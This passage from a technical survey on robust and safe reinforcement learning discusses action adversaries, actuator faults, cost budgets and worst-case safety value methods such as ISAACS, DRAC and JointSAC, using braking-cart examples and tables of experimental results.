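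$$P_\nu(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu(s)}\left[P(s'\mid s,b)\right]$$

The uncertainty set contains one such model for every adversary policy $\nu$. The absolute differences from the nominal probabilities add up to at most $2\alpha$, so the set fits inside the one that Russel and colleagues used if that set's radius is $2\alpha$. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes this close relation to sets based on total variation, which is half the sum of those differences. But the action adversary is weaker, because it can only shift probability to states that some action could have reached.

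Blending the adversary's action with the agent's has the same effect as taking a nearby action under the nominal dynamics. If commands run from −1 to 1, the executed action can lie anywhere within $\alpha$ of $(1-\alpha)a$. With $\alpha=0.25$, a command of 0.5 can become anything from 0.125 to 0.625. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds a bounded disturbance $\delta$ to the command, so the range of possible disturbances doesn't depend on the command. Its adversary lowers the reward, and there is no cost budget.

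Both adversaries act only through the robot's own motors, so they can't reproduce a gust that pushes a car sideways if the car can only steer, accelerate and brake. They also can't reproduce the effect of a downhill slope on a cart already at full forward thrust, because the cart then accelerates faster than any command could make it on level ground. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't handle every worst case, and accept this limitation in exchange for not having to specify an uncertainty set.

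For random replacement without a budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The adversary's action takes effect only when the agent's does not, so the agent can choose the action with the highest value. Under blending, randomizing can help the agent. Suppose the reward is the absolute value of the executed action, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the reward is 0. An agent that picks 1 or −1 with equal probability gets 0.5 on average, whatever the adversary does. Tessler and colleagues nevertheless trained deterministic neural networks for both versions, and describe their method for blending as a heuristic.

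They also prove strong duality for random replacement, but the result concerns the order in which the agent and the adversary choose, not the Lagrange multiplier. The cooling machine shows the effect of a budget. When the machine's nominal failure probability is 0.5 and $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary can halve the chance that the machine starts to cool, just as a failure probability of 0.75 does. The agent therefore needs the same "cool" probability of 0.421, so no deterministic policy is optimal any more. The guaranteed reward falls from 1.727 to 1.698 because this adversary can also start the cooling when the agent didn't choose "cool".

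The duality gap disappears, however. With separate adversaries for reward and cooling, a multiplier of about 0.80 makes 0.421 the agent's best choice, though by a margin of less than 0.001. The difference between the two worst cases is now the same whatever the agent does, whereas it grew with the agent's attempts to cool when the failure probability was uncertain. This may not hold in other problems.

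### Which action should the cost count?

Whether the program computes the cost from the intended or the executed action matters for limits on torque, energy or motor temperature. It makes no difference for costs that depend only on the state, such as those for falls and collisions.

Tessler and colleagues base the reward on the executed action. If a designer does the same with the cost, the adversary can use up the agent's budget directly. Suppose full thrust has a cost of 1 per step, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Randomly replacing actions with full thrust then adds an average cost of 0.1 per step, or a discounted total of 10, even if the agent never chooses full thrust. With a budget of 5, no policy can satisfy the constraint, and the multiplier rises without limit. If the cost is based on the intended action instead, it reflects only the agent's own choices and leaves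 out any wear the adversary causes.

Whether the constraint should apply to the intended or the executed action depends on what the adversary represents. If faulty electronics corrupt the signal before it reaches the motor, the motor performs the executed action, so the constraint should apply to that one. If blending represents wind or a heavy load, the motor performs the intended action, so the constraint should apply to that instead. A weakened motor may need both, for example if it draws full current but produces half the torque.

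A related problem is which action to credit during learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a "shield" replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, the opposite of what an adversary does. If the agent credits the resulting reward to the unsafe action it proposed, it may keep proposing that action, so the shield has to stay on after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes treating such a correction as part of the environment from treating it as part of the policy. With an adversary, the critic of Tessler and colleagues estimates the value of executed actions. When the agent's action is blended with the adversary's, the agent therefore has to compute its gradient at the blended action, and the same would apply with a cost critic.

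Their experiments measured only reward. In most of the simulated bodies, training against either adversary produced policies that coped better with changed masses and random actions, and often did better without disturbances too. They also tried collecting data without the adversary's interference, which would make training on a real robot less dangerous. This kept most of the benefit for blending but not for random replacement. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later adapted random replacement to safety constraints as a baseline, training the adversary to raise the cost.

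### A braking cart

A cart moving at 2 m/s can brake or accelerate at up to 4 m/s². With full braking, it stops in $v^2/(2\times4)=0.5$ m. If an adversary with $\alpha=0.25$ blends in full forward thrust, the deceleration drops to $0.75\times4-0.25\times4=2$ m/s², the same as with a half-strength brake, and the cart needs 1.0 m to stop.

Under random replacement, the cart brakes at 4 m/s² three-quarters of the time and accelerates at 4 m/s² the rest of the time. The average is again 2 m/s², but the stopping distance now depends on luck. These are the results if the adversary gets a new chance to intervene every 0.1 seconds:

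| Disturbance | Average deceleration | Average stopping distance | Runs longer than 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 m/s² | 0.5 m | 0% |
| Blending, $\alpha=0.25$ | 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 0% |
| Brake at half strength | 2 m/s² | 1.0 m | 0% |
| Random replacement, $\alpha=0.25$ | 2 m/s² | 1.3 m | 16% |

Under random replacement, about 24% of runs have no interference and stop in 0.5 m, while 47% need more than 1 m. If the cart starts braking 2 m from a wall, it hits the wall in about 16% of runs. The policy still satisfies a constraint of at most 0.2 expected collisions per run.

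The result also depends on the time step. At 0.01 seconds, the average distance is 1.03 m and runs longer than 2 m are very rare, because many short interventions average out. The same $\alpha$ is therefore a much milder test for a controller with a shorter time step.

### Weak, dead and stuck actuators

Engineers usually model lost effectiveness by multiplying the command for each actuator $j$ by a health value $h_j$ between 0 and 1:

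$$a^{\text{exec}}_j=h_j\,a_j$$

A health value $h_j$ of 1 means a healthy actuator, and 0 means a dead one. If commands run from −1 to 1 and the agent's policy is deterministic, a blending adversary can reproduce any health value down to $1-2\alpha$ by choosing $b_j=(h_j-1+\alpha)\,a_j/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.25$, it can therefore reproduce any loss of up to half of each actuator's strength. It can also create worse conditions, such as pushing the cart forward when the agent commands nothing, which a weak brake cannot do. A drone's rotors usually push in only one direction, so their commands run from 0 to 1, and the adversary needs $\alpha=0.5$ to reproduce half strength.

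This becomes impractical for severe faults. To reproduce a single dead joint, blending needs $\alpha=0.5$, which would let the adversary cancel every joint at once. Random replacement rarely lasts, whereas a broken motor usually stays broken. With $\alpha=0.1$, the chance that the adversary controls ten steps in a row is one in ten billion.

Actuators can also get stuck. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each aileron and the rudder by two numbers, one for whether it is stuck and one for the angle. A blending adversary would need $\alpha=1$ to hold a surface at one extreme while the agent commands the opposite extreme. In a robot controlled by motor torque, even an adversary with $\alpha=1$ may be unable to reproduce a locked joint, because the joint can resist more force than its motor can produce.

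An adversary that chooses which parts to break avoids these difficulties. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve in this way. Their adversary is a search rather than a neural network:

1. Test the current policy with each joint disabled in turn, and keep the fault that lowers performance most.
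2. With that joint still disabled, add the next most harmful fault, up to a maximum number.
3. Train the policy under this combination for a set number of episodes, then search again.

For two faults among nine joints, this takes at most 18 tests, compared with 36 for testing every pair. The saving grows with the number of faults, and four among twelve joints would take at most 48 tests instead of 495. However, the method can miss the worst pair, because two joints may matter only when both fail.

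Yang and colleagues also tell the policy which joints have failed. Without this information, training did not produce a successful policy. On the real hand, with random noise added to the actions, the robust policy succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts and an ordinary one in 3. But the ordinary policy had already failed on the real hand in another test with every joint working, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of noise alone. Yang and colleagues measured success and set no cost budget.

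Telling the agent about the fault also simplifies the constrained problem. If a fault is known and permanent, the agent faces an ordinary constrained MDP, which has no duality gap under Slater's condition. But each fault needs its own budget and multiplier. If a single budget covers the average over all faults, a brake failure that occurs in 2% of runs and always causes a crash adds only 0.02 collisions per run, which a budget of 0.05 would allow.

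On a real robot, the agent usually has to estimate the fault. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, trained a network to estimate the health of every joint from the last ten steps of observations and actions. In simulation, they set the health of the faulty joints to 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0. The table gives some of their results, as average reward except for the drawer task:

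| Task | Ordinary policy | Trained with faults | Trained with faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda arm, opening a drawer | 59.6% success | 64.8% success | 72.6% success |

Exposure to faults helped much less on its own than when combined with an estimate of what was wrong. Zhang and colleagues sampled the faults instead of having an adversary choose them. They also report averages, which can hide a fault combination that makes the robot fall every time.

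### Faults at the worst moment

An adversary can also choose when a fault happens. Suppose a cart drives at 2 m/s towards a wall 10 m away and plans to start braking at full strength 0.6 m from it, but a fault cuts the brake to half strength. The agent notices at once and brakes as soon as it needs to, so an early fault does no harm. But if the fault comes when the cart is between 1.0 m and 0.2 m from the wall, the cart can't stop in time. An adversary can cause a crash every time by choosing a moment in that range, while a fault at a random moment of the 5.2-second run causes one about 9% of the time.

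Mguni (2019), in *Cutting Your Losses*, models this as a game between a controller and a "stopper". The stopper decides at each state whether to cause the fault now or wait. In the example of a broken actuator, the reward after the fault is $G(s)$, the most that the robot can still earn from state $s$ with its remaining actuators. The value of the game satisfies:

$$J(s)=\min\left\{\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,J(s')\right],\;G(s)\right\}$$

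The first term is the value if the stopper waits, and the second is the value if it acts. Mguni proves that the game has a well-defined value, that repeatedly applying this equation converges to it, and that the stopper should act as soon as $G(s)$ is no higher than $J(s)$. A version of Q-learning, which learns values from experience, can approximate the solution without a model of the dynamics. The paper has no experiments and no separate cost budget.

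Against a single known type of fault, the robot's best policy is to act as though the fault had already happened. It can do this because a healthy robot can do anything that a robot with broken actuators can. This policy guarantees $G(s)$ whenever the fault comes. The stopper can hold the robot to that value by causing the fault immediately, so it gains nothing by waiting against this policy. The cart, for example, should always start braking 1.0 m from the wall. The same policy protects a cost budget if the cost depends on states and executed actions, because the robot then behaves identically before and after the fault.

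Timing matters again if any of several actuators might fail, since the robot can't imitate all those faults at once. It also matters if the agent takes time to notice the fault. In either case, random fault schedules in training may rarely produce the dangerous moments, which is a reason to use a stopper that learns.

### Fault tolerance with an explicit cost

Most recent work on faulty robots focuses on keeping them moving. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a policy that lets a 68 kg four-legged robot change its stepping frequency when a joint suddenly loses all torque. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) detects which actuator has failed and activates a part of the policy that specialises in that fault, but evaluates the result by total reward. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), which studies a legged robot with an arm,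 earlier studies focus on balance, gait recovery and following speed commands. A robot can do well on all of these and still exceed a limit on collisions or joint loads.

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, did measure a separate cost. They removed and restored the legs of a simulated half-cheetah and a four-legged ant every million steps while the agent kept learning. The cost counted steps above a speed limit, 3.21 m/s for the half-cheetah and 2.62 m/s for the ant. They compared five main approaches:

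- PPO ignores the cost.
- CPO restricts each policy update to keep the cost within its limit.
- PPO-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier.
- CPPO-PID adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, which also takes into account past costs and how fast the cost is changing.
- Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, and penalises changes to network weights that were important for earlier versions of the body.

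| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: cost | Ant: reward | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 831 | 2,676 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 |

The costs are totals from training, averaged over visits to each version of the body. Safe EWC clearly had the lowest cost on the ant, but its half-cheetah cost varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 452) that its lower cost than CPO there means little. Violations rose for every method when the body changed, although the speed limit stayed the same. This supports treating the moment of a fault as a separate danger.

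A speed limit is a poor test of fault tolerance, though, because a robot that has lost its legs tends to slow down. Coursey and colleagues note that a bad policy usually doesn't violate the limit. Their experiments also had no adversary, and the agent knew when its body had changed.

*Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) uses a more demanding criterion. In simulation, a drone has to land with one of its four motors at 49.6% effectiveness. A landing counts as safe only if the drone meets five limits at first touchdown: a vertical speed of at most 0.35 m/s, a horizontal speed of at most 0.25 m/s, a tilt of at most 12°, a rotation rate of at most 1.5 radians per second and a position within 0.75 m of the target. Here the fault makes the limits harder to meet. The controller is not an adversarially trained policy,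 and the experimenters tell it which motor has failed and how badly.

Faults can also make a constraint impossible to meet. If the cart is 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s when its brake drops to half strength, no policy can prevent a collision. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) warns that an impossible constraint makes an ordinary multiplier grow without limit. That paper constrains how quickly a drone's tracking error must shrink, chooses a rate that the actuators can achieve from every state, and regularises the multiplier to keep it bounded. Training against an adversary that breaks actuators could similarly exclude faults that no policy could survive, or start episodes far enough from danger.

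*Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees* (2025) replaces the expected-cost budget with a condition that must hold at all times. It models an actuator fault as an unknown but bounded addition to the control input, and uses control barrier functions to restrict the input so that the system never leaves a safe region. For the cart, this would rule out the policy that hits the wall in 16% of runs, even though a budget of 0.2 collisions allows that policy.

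## Can the agent be kept safe at every step instead of on average?

An agent can stay within an expected-cost budget and still fail occasionally, as the braking cart does when it crashes into the wall in 16% of runs. Taking the worst case over an uncertainty set doesn't change this, because the expected cost under the worst dynamics is still an average over chance events and starting states. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* that the danger at one state is averaged over the whole trajectory.

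A budget of zero would in principle rule out every failure, because each failure has a positive cost that nothing can offset. But the measured excess cost could then never be negative, so the Lagrange multiplier could never fall, and every collision during exploration would permanently raise the weight on cost. Slater's condition would also fail, since no policy can keep its cost strictly below zero.

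Another approach drops the sum of costs and scores each trajectory by its worst moment.

### The safety margin and the robust safe set

The designer first defines a safety margin $g(s)$, a number that is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. For the cart, it can be the distance to the wall, with positions beyond the wall counted as negative. For a walking robot, it can be the maximum safe tilt minus the current tilt. If there are several requirements, $g(s)$ is the smallest of their margins.

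The agent then tries to keep the lowest margin of the whole trajectory as high as possible, while the adversary tries to push it down:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;g(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

This safety value depends only on the worst moment, so a thousand safe steps can't make up for one collision. The states where $V(s)$ is zero or higher form the robust safe set. From any of them, some policy keeps the agent out of the failure states forever, whatever the adversary does within its disturbance bound. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, stress that this policy is chosen before the disturbance, so the same policy has to work against every possible one.

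A blending adversary with $\alpha=0.25$ halves the cart's braking to 2 m/s², so the safety value at a distance $x$ from the wall and a speed $v$ towards it is $x-v^2/4$. At 2 m/s, the robust safe set starts 1.0 m from the wall, compared with 0.5 m without an adversary. Between 0.5 m and 1.0 m, an undisturbed cart could still stop, but the adversary can force a crash.

Li and colleagues used a similar problem to check whether a neural network can learn this set. Their agent pushes a mass along a line with a force of up to 1, the adversary pushes with up to 0.5, and both the position and the speed must stay between −2 and 2. The exact safe set is known for this problem. Ignoring the small time step, it covers 83% of the permitted states without an adversary and 67% with one. The learned boundaries closely matched the true ones in both cases.

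Control theorists have long calculated such sets on a grid, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, five variables need ten billion cells, and a robot with 36 variables would need $10^{72}$. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables, so robots with more need an approximation, which reinforcement learning can provide.

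### The safety Bellman equation

The safety value of a state depends on its own margin and on the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s)=\min\left\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_b V(s')\right\}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $b$ is the adversary's and $s'$ is the next state. The correct safety value satisfies the equation, but so do some wrong ones. For example, if no state has a margin below −5, a value of −5 for every state satisfies it. A program that started from this estimate would never correct it.

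A discount factor removes the extra solutions:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\left\{g(s),\;\max_a\min_b V(s')\right\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ can be read as giving the episode a probability $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, in which case the current margin counts. With discounting, each update reduces the difference between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. This solution approaches the true safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

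For any smaller $\gamma$, the equation is too optimistic, because it mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the worst future one. For the cart at 2 m/s, with time steps of 0.1 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 moves the boundary of the safe set from 1.0 m to 0.96 m. A factor of 0.85 moves it to 0.57 m, which would label many unsafe states as safe. Programs therefore often start with a low factor, which makes learning easier, and raise it during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) points out that some discounted formulations change the original problem in this way, and proposes one that keeps the boundary in the right place. MAGICS uses a more cautious discount, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a chance of losing safety immediately.

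### An adversary that sees the action first

In the safety Bellman equation, the minimum over $b$ comes after the maximum over $a$, so the adversary picks its disturbance after seeing the agent's action. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an informational advantage.

Suppose a drone has to pass a pillar on the left or the right, and an adversary controls a gust that can blow it into the pillar from either side. If the adversary sees which side the drone has chosen, it can cause a crash every time. If the adversary has to choose the gust without seeing the drone's choice, a drone that picks a side at random crashes half the time. This counts as an improvement under an expected-cost budget, but not in the safety game, because a crash is still possible. Li and colleagues proved in their work on dual robustness that,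 for deterministic dynamics, randomizing never improves the safety value.

Letting the adversary choose after seeing the agent's action makes it stronger than real wind, which can't react to a motor command that the drone has only just chosen. The robust safe set may be smaller than necessary as a result, but its guarantee also covers every disturbance chosen with less information. For the cart, the order of moves makes no difference, since pushing towards the wall is always the adversary's best choice.

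Safety at every step also requires a firm limit on the disturbances. Under random replacement, the adversary could by chance control the cart for twenty steps in a row. This is extremely unlikely but possible from any state, so no state is safe forever and the robust safe set is empty. A designer would then have to accept a small probability of failure or rule out such long runs of adversary control.

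### ISAACS and the simulated fallback

ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), by Hsu and colleagues, trains a safety policy against a disturbance policy in simulated games, without any task reward. The safety policy tries to avoid failure, and the disturbance policy tries to cause it. A critic learns the safety value, and both policies train on its estimates. ISAACS also plays policies from different stages of training against one another and ranks them on a leaderboard, which reduces the risk of keeping a policy that can beat only its latest opponent.

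The trained networks may still be wrong in some states, so Hsu and colleagues don't rely on them directly. They add a safety filter, a program that checks each action of a separate task policy before the robot carries it out:

1. The filter predicts where the robot will be after the proposed action.
2. From there, it simulates the safety policy and calculates all the positions that the allowed disturbances could lead to.
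3. If all of these positions are free of collisions, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback plan that the filter approved at an earlier step.

The guarantee comes from this simulation, not the networks, so a badly trained safety policy would make the filter reject more actions but wouldn't let an unsafe one pass. But the designer needs a model of the robot with a known limit on its error, and the robot has to run the simulation at every step.

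Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to calculate the true worst-case disturbance on a grid. Against this disturbance, the car with the filter never left the safe region, although the filter was somewhat more cautious than the exact solution. The learned networks on their own usually performed well but sometimes failed. The test was unusually strict because the adversary was an exact solution, not another neural network.

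*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) moves the same game into a learned simulator, for systems whose physics and disturbances are hard to write down. It also gives the adversary a separate learning rate.

### Adding a reward: SAC-RIS and DRAC

A policy that only maximises the safety value is of little practical use because it keeps as far from danger as possible. A cart following it would never go near the wall, even if its job were to park there. Li and colleagues observed that in each state the agent only needs an action whose safety value is not negative, so it can choose the most rewarding of these.

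The SAC-RIS algorithm (soft actor-critic with robust invariant set) learns the safety value with a safety policy and an adversary, much as ISAACS does. At the same time, it trains a task policy to maximise reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the safety value of that policy's actions at zero or above.

However, SAC-RIS still relies on an average, because it has one multiplier for all states and applies it to the mean safety value over a batch of recorded states. If nine states have a value of 1 and the tenth has a value of −5, the average is 0.4 and the constraint appears to hold. The constraint may also miss the worst disturbance for the task policy. The adversary learns the worst disturbance for the safety policy's action, and the constraint uses that same disturbance to evaluate the task policy's action.

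The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to reach a target while keeping a pole within 0.2 radians of upright. In the other, a drone had to fly in a circle without going too high or too low. The adversary could use up to half the agent's maximum force or thrust. SAC-RIS ended training with no violations, while two methods that had trained without an adversary violated the constraint substantially. When there were no disturbances, SAC-RIS earned about as much reward as they did.

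These tests used the adversary that SAC-RIS had trained with, which the other two methods had never faced. Li and colleagues also report considerable violations during training and conclude that SAC-RIS should learn only in a simulator.

Dually Robust Actor-Critic (DRAC), the two-adversary algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed in the same year, aims to keep the agent safe at every step instead of on average. Its theoretical version repeats two steps. First, it improves the safety policy against the worst safety adversary, which gives a robust safe set and the allowed actions for each state in it. Then it improves the task policy against the worst performance adversary, using only allowed actions. In states outside the set, where failure may be unavoidable, the task policy copies the safety policy.

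Restricting the actions turns the constrained problem into an ordinary zero-sum game with fewer actions in each state. It therefore needs no Lagrange multiplier and can't have the duality gap that can arise with an expected-cost budget, even though reward and safety have different worst cases. Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to their optimum and that the estimated safe set only grows during training. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact evaluation of each policy.

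With continuous actions, a program can't list all the allowed actions, so the practical version of DRAC uses a multiplier instead. This multiplier is a neural network that gives each state its own weight. That weight can rise where the policy is unsafe and stay low elsewhere, so safe states no longer compensate for dangerous ones. Li and colleagues report that DRAC stayed safe and earned high rewards without an adversary, against a safety adversary, and against a performance adversary.

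### Learned barrier functions

A safety filter that steps in only at the last moment can make a robot jerk back and forth, because the task policy keeps heading for the boundary and the filter keeps overruling it. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently by limiting how quickly the safety value may fall. For example, if the value can lose at most 10% of its current size per step, a value that starts above zero can approach zero but never drop below it.

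If the cart is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, its safety value is 1.0. Holding that speed for 0.1 seconds could lower the value to 0.69 in the worst case. A switching filter permits this, since 0.69 is still above zero. A barrier filter requires at least 0.9, so it applies about two-thirds of full braking.

Engineers usually derive barrier functions by hand from the equations of motion, and the result often covers only part of the robust safe set. Oh and colleagues proved that the safety value is itself a valid barrier function and that it covers the whole set. They learn it by adversarial training, as in ISAACS, together with a critic $Q(s,a,b)$ that estimates the safety value after a given action and disturbance. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies:

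$$\min_b Q(s,a,b)\;\ge\;\beta(V(s))$$

In the cart example, $\beta(V)=0.9V$. The check needs only the two learned functions, so it also works when the simulator is a black box. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reinforcement learning in that case, but prefers classical methods when the equations are known and there are few state variables.

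Oh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, against a disturbance policy trained as a best response. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the barrier filter, in 38% with a switching filter and in 16% with no filter. The switching filter would have been just as safe with exact safety values, so its failures suggest errors in the learned values. It waits until the value is almost zero before acting, which leaves little room for such errors. With only 50 trials, the barrier filter's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

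### JointSAC: one value for reward and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use neither a filter nor a Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm, JointSAC, learns a joint value in which the safety value acts as a ceiling on reward:

$$Q(s,a,b)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,\,Kg(s)\}+\gamma\min\left\{r+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\min_{b'}Q(s',a',b')\right],\;K\,Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}(s,a,b)\right\}$$

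Here $Q^{\pi}_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety value of the agent's current policy, and the constant $K$ converts safety into units of reward. If neither ceiling applies, the formula reduces to the usual sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. But an action with a negative safety value gets a low joint value, however much reward it would bring.

The choice of $K$ matters, as a simplified example with three actions shows. It leaves out the small first term and the discount:

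| Action | Future reward | Safety value | Joint value, $K=1{,}000$ | Joint value, $K=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and safe | 100 | 0.2 | **100** | 20 |
| Faster but unsafe | 150 | −0.1 | −100 | −10 |
| Slow and very safe | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | **50** |

The agent avoids the unsafe action in both cases. But with the smaller $K$, the ceiling also cuts off the reward of the fast, safe action, and the agent becomes too cautious.

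The two values depend on each other. The joint value determines the policy, the policy determines the safety value, and the safety value limits the joint value. A tiny change in the joint value can change which action is best, and so abruptly change the safety value. Rao and colleagues therefore give the safety critic a higher learning rate than the joint critic, so that it can keep up with the current policy while the joint critic changes slowly.

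They prove that the agent stays in the robust safe set against every sequence of allowed disturbances, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and disturbances, the estimates stay bounded, and sampling errors average to zero.
- The joint critic's learning rate becomes vanishingly small compared with the safety critic's.
- Training starts close to a joint value that already separates safe actions from unsafe ones.
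- For every action that could take the agent out of the safe set, the safety critic gives a clearly negative value under at least one disturbance that would do so.
- $K$ is large enough.

Because of its starting condition, the theorem explains why a safe policy stays safe during further training, but not how an unsafe one becomes safe. The theorem also gives no protection while the agent explores. The condition on the safety critic is an assumption that rules out mistakes caused by averaging over random next states. For example, a 90% chance of a value of 1 and a 10% chance of −5 would average to 0.4, which looks safe.

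A further theorem shows that the agent earns the highest reward any safe policy can, if every policy it might settle on keeps its safety value above some positive number $\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1 per step, $K$ must be at least $101/\delta$. If policies may come within 0.01 of the boundary, $K$ must be at least about 10,000.

Rao and colleagues tested the effect of $K$ on a small problem without disturbances, where they could calculate everything exactly. None of the methods left the safe region. At $K=20{,}000$ the joint method was optimal, but at 10,000 it lost an average of 0.54 in discounted reward, and at 1,000 it lost 5.6. A much simpler method, which learned reward and safety separately and then picked the most rewarding safe action, lost only 0.30.

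JointSAC replaces the exact tables with neural networks. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the formal guarantee, so the evidence for JointSAC's safety is experimental. JointSAC also does not meet the conditions on the learning rates and on $K$. Its safety critic learns only twice as fast as the joint critic, and $K$ is between 200 and 1,200 because higher values can make training unstable.

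### Tests with pushes to the torso

The experiments covered 11 simulated environments. In three, a hopper, a two-legged walker or a pole on a cart had to stay upright. In the other eight, two versions each of an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker earned reward for running but incurred a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. An adversary pushed the torso to make the robot fall or exceed the limit. Rao and colleagues chose the largest pushes that did not cause many violations for every method, from 2.5 units of force for the ant to 30 for the upright walker.

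They compared JointSAC with a switching safety filter and three methods for constrained MDPs. PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian use a multiplier, and PCPO projects each new policy back towards the constraint. All three trained against an adversary that attacked the Lagrangian and could see the agent's action. The cost budget was zero. Each method trained five times per environment, and each trained policy ran for 300 test episodes. These are some of the results, as average reward with the average cost per episode in brackets:

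| Environment | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, upright | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
| Walker, upright | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant, speed limit (v1) | 941 (0.00) | 633 (0.00) | 63 (1.03) | 582 (0.97) |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit (v0) | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) | 2,256 (0.15) |
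| Hopper, speed limit (v0) | 1,056 (0.00) | 974 (0.00) | 1,016 (1.38) | 1,046 (17.06) |
| Walker, speed limit (v1) | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) | 433 (0.60) |

JointSAC's average cost was at most 0.03 in all 11 environments, and it earned the highest reward in six. Apart from a virtual tie on the pole, every method that earned more had a higher cost. The safety filter came closest to JointSAC on safety, with an average cost of 0.01 or less in eight environments. JointSAC's main advantage over the filter was its reward, which was usually much higher.

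The largest cost in the table, PPO-Lagrangian's 152.87 on the half-cheetah, has a standard deviation of 341.14 over the five training runs. One run with a cost of about 764 and four runs near zero would produce almost exactly these figures. Adversarial training with a multiplier seems to have worked in most runs and failed completely in one. The zero budget may have contributed to the uneven results, since under it the usual update could never lower the multiplier after an early mistake.

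JointSAC's average cost is misleading in a similar way. On the upright hopper, its cost is 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.08. A fall ends the episode in this task, so the cost is the share of episodes with a fall. With five runs, these figures are possible only if nearly all the falls came from one run. That run's policy fell in about 17% of its episodes, while the other four hardly ever fell. An engineer would deploy a single policy, so the variation between runs matters more than the average.

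Rao and colleagues also set $K$ in each environment to the highest value that caused no violations or instability, which favours JointSAC on the measure they report. They don't specify which adversary pushed the robots in the final tests. They also don't describe training a new adversary as a best response to the finished policies, so the low costs don't establish safety against the worst push of the permitted size. If each method faced the adversary it had trained with, a method with a weak adversary would have had an easier test.

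## How strong should the adversary be?

Rao and colleagues chose the size of their adversary's pushes by trial and error. Most designers do something similar, although the choice can determine whether training works at all.

An agent learns little from a weak adversary. In *Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target in a room with one obstacle. They tested it against a skilled moving obstacle and two stationary ones in random places. Robots trained with a stationary or randomly moving obstacle scored 0. Training against an obstacle that learned to get in the way raised the score to 0.13, or 0.39 if the obstacle became skilled gradually. The paper labels these scores as percentages, but they are more likely fractions. Collisions only lowered the robot's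 reward, and there was no cost budget.

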